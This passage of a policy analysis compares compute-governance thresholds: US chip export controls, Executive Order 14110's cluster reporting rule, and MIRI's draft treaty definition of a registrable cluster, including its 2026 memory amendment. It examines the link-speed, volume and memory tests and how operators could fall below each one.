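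The export limit therefore made training more awkward but did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model. However, DeepSeek's run used less than a fifth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so it is only weak evidence about what H800s could do in a run a hundred times larger.

### Why the link test disappeared

A year later the agency removed the link test from its main chip control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that other chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability." Under the new rule, a data-center chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more needs a license regardless of its link speed, which includes the H800, with a score of about 15,800.

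The new rule also introduced performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scores at least 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. This was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, a practice that an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds."

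For example, an H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.5. If a manufacturer cut the design into four equal chips, each would score 3,960, below the main threshold, but would still fall under the second test because its density would be the same as the original's. Ten equal chips would score 1,584 each and fall outside both tests. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, and the main control no longer covers the speed of those connections.

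Export law still includes a link-speed threshold. A separate entry in the 2022 rule requires a license to sell chips to countries such as Iran and North Korea if the chips can exchange 150 gigabytes per second or perform 8 trillion operations per second. The 2023 rule changed only a technical note to that entry.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had much slower arithmetic than the H800 but the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the government now required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government began granting H20 licenses that summer, but the requirement suggests that officials had also become concerned about chips with fast links and slow arithmetic.

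### Volume in place of speed

The same export controls restrict parts for supercomputers in China and define a supercomputer partly by physical size. The system must be able to perform at least 100 × 10^15 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 × 10^15 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 meters square and 3 meters high. Around 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit figure.

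When a company asked whether the type of interconnect mattered, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had in mind thousands of processor cores in one place with a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, but it did not make the network a separate requirement. The definition excludes machines that work together over the internet across long distances.

Volume is easy to check from a floor plan, but it is a poor substitute for link speed because an operator could put half the servers in another room and connect them by fiber with little effect on training. Another commenter noted that a customer could quietly upgrade a computer after the sale until it passed the threshold. The agency answered that it would keep naming organizations involved with supercomputers on its public list of restricted buyers, and didn't expect exporters to get a signed statement from every computer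 user in China. That may be reasonable for exporters, who have little access to the site after a sale, but treaty inspectors would need to return to check for upgrades.

### The American reporting rule

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. Ansari gives the same figures for network speed and computing power. The machines needed only to be "transitively connected," so two servers counted as connected if both had a link to a third.

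This threshold was high. The order did not specify a number format, so reaching 10^20 operations per second took about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 in 16-bit. The example site, with 16,384 H100s, would have been exempt by either count, yet it could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. The government would probably still have heard about such a run from the developer, because the order separately required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

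The link speed was also ambiguous, because the order did not say whether to measure one cable or the combined bandwidth of all the cables leaving a machine. This hardly mattered in 2023, when large clusters typically used links of 200 or 400 gigabits per second. But a newer multi-plane network, with eight planes of 100 gigabits per second, can join 131,072 accelerators with no link faster than that. Such a cluster would not count if the rule applied to individual links.

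In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules that raised the threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which made it easier for a network that splits each accelerator's bandwidth across several links to fall below it. OpenAI has run a pretraining job on 50,000 accelerators using a network with four planes of 200 gigabits per second each. Each accelerator has 800 gigabits per second in total, but the network would not qualify if each link were counted separately. A rule that added up the links from each accelerator would cover this network.

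President Trump revoked the order before the department issued a final rule. According to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), he did so on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, not the later order that Ansari names. Ansari still regards the reporting requirement as a useful precedent because it showed that a government could administer such a system. But nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if an operator had something to hide.

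### MIRI's 25-gigabit line

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid pretraining runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would allow pretraining between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. To enforce this, it would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI counts chips as one cluster if any of three things is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
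- They are networked to work on something together.

The authors wanted a threshold high enough that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident, but low enough to stop anyone from linking unregistered clusters to train a dangerous model. They chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no homes or workplaces other than data centers have connections that fast. Rahman cites figures showing that the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so the threshold is about 80 times the average download speed.

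It therefore separates data centers from households quite well. It doesn't separate links that are useful for training from links that aren't, since Rahman's simulated sites trained together over 100 megabits per second. The draft already covered those sites because they were working together, but a verifier would have to prove that they were. An evader whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

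The wording also leaves unclear which connections to add, and a treaty would have to define them. If the sum includes every site's internet connection, 250 sites with 100 megabits per second each reach 25 gigabits per second. But 250 unrelated customers of one internet provider could also reach that total, and the wording can't be meant to cover them.

### The memory amendment

In April 2026 MIRI kept the link speed threshold unchanged and added one for memory. Under its proposal, a set of chips now counts as a registrable cluster if it exceeds either the computing power or the accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s.

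The original definition favored chips with a lot of memory and modest computing power. In Rahman's tables, 50 A100s fall just below the computing limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 250 billion parameters. They also cost less, at $7,000 each compared with $25,000 for an H100. This table shows how many chips of each kind a site could hold without registering, based on Rahman's figures for their speed and memory.

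| Accelerator | Memory of each, in gigabytes | Original definition | Amended definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 64 | 49 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 26 | 10 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 144 | 16 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Google TPU v5e | 16 | 80 | 80 |

The amendment doesn't affect sites with 16 H100s, but it covers the arrangements that suit an evader best. Rahman's cheapest way to match Llama 3.1 405B's training compute used 625 sites with 50 A100s each, all of which would now have to register.

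The fivefold increase in the number of sites may hinder an evader more than the extra cost would. MIRI expects that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites and that technicians would visit each one. Any of those technicians could report the operation, and the agreement would offer whistleblowers rewards and protection.

The new limit doesn't count the server's ordinary memory, where an evader could keep the optimizer state, though this would mean moving more data during each step. The accelerators would then need to hold only 4 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes could fit a model with up to 320 billion parameters, minus some room for activations, compared with Rahman's estimate of 91 billion. Counting all the memory in a server would prevent this, but the limit might then also cover ordinary servers with a few AI chips and a lot of memory.

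### How the criteria combine

In this table, speeds are in gigabits per second so that they are easier to compare.

| Rule | What the speed applies to | Speed | Role of the speed test | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule, 2022 | One chip, all connections in both directions | 4,800 | Required along with computing power | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | Network within one data center | Over 100 | Required along with computing power | None |
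| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Network between machines | Over 300 | Required along with computing power | None |
| MIRI's original draft | Sum of bandwidth between servers | Over 25 | One of three ways to count as a cluster | None |
| MIRI's amended draft | Sum of bandwidth between servers | Over 25 | One of three ways to count as a cluster | 1,280 gigabytes |

How a rule uses its speed threshold matters more than the number it sets. The American rules covered a chip or cluster only if it was both powerful and well connected, so companies could avoid the rules by slowing the links, as NVIDIA did with the H800. Under MIRI's definition, slow links exempt only chips that are in different places and not working together. An operator who unplugged every cable in a hall of 60,000 H100s would not have had to report a cluster under the executive order, but would still have to register the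 hall under MIRI's draft. MIRI's approach seems safer, since technicians could plug the cables back in within days.

MIRI's definition, however, covers far more sites. Seventeen H100s in one room would need registration even if they had never exchanged any data, while the executive order would have applied only to a few of the largest clusters in the world. An agreement that limits training to 10^24 FLOP probably needs a registration threshold this low, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in two years. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold could be much higher, and inspectors would have fewer networks to examine.
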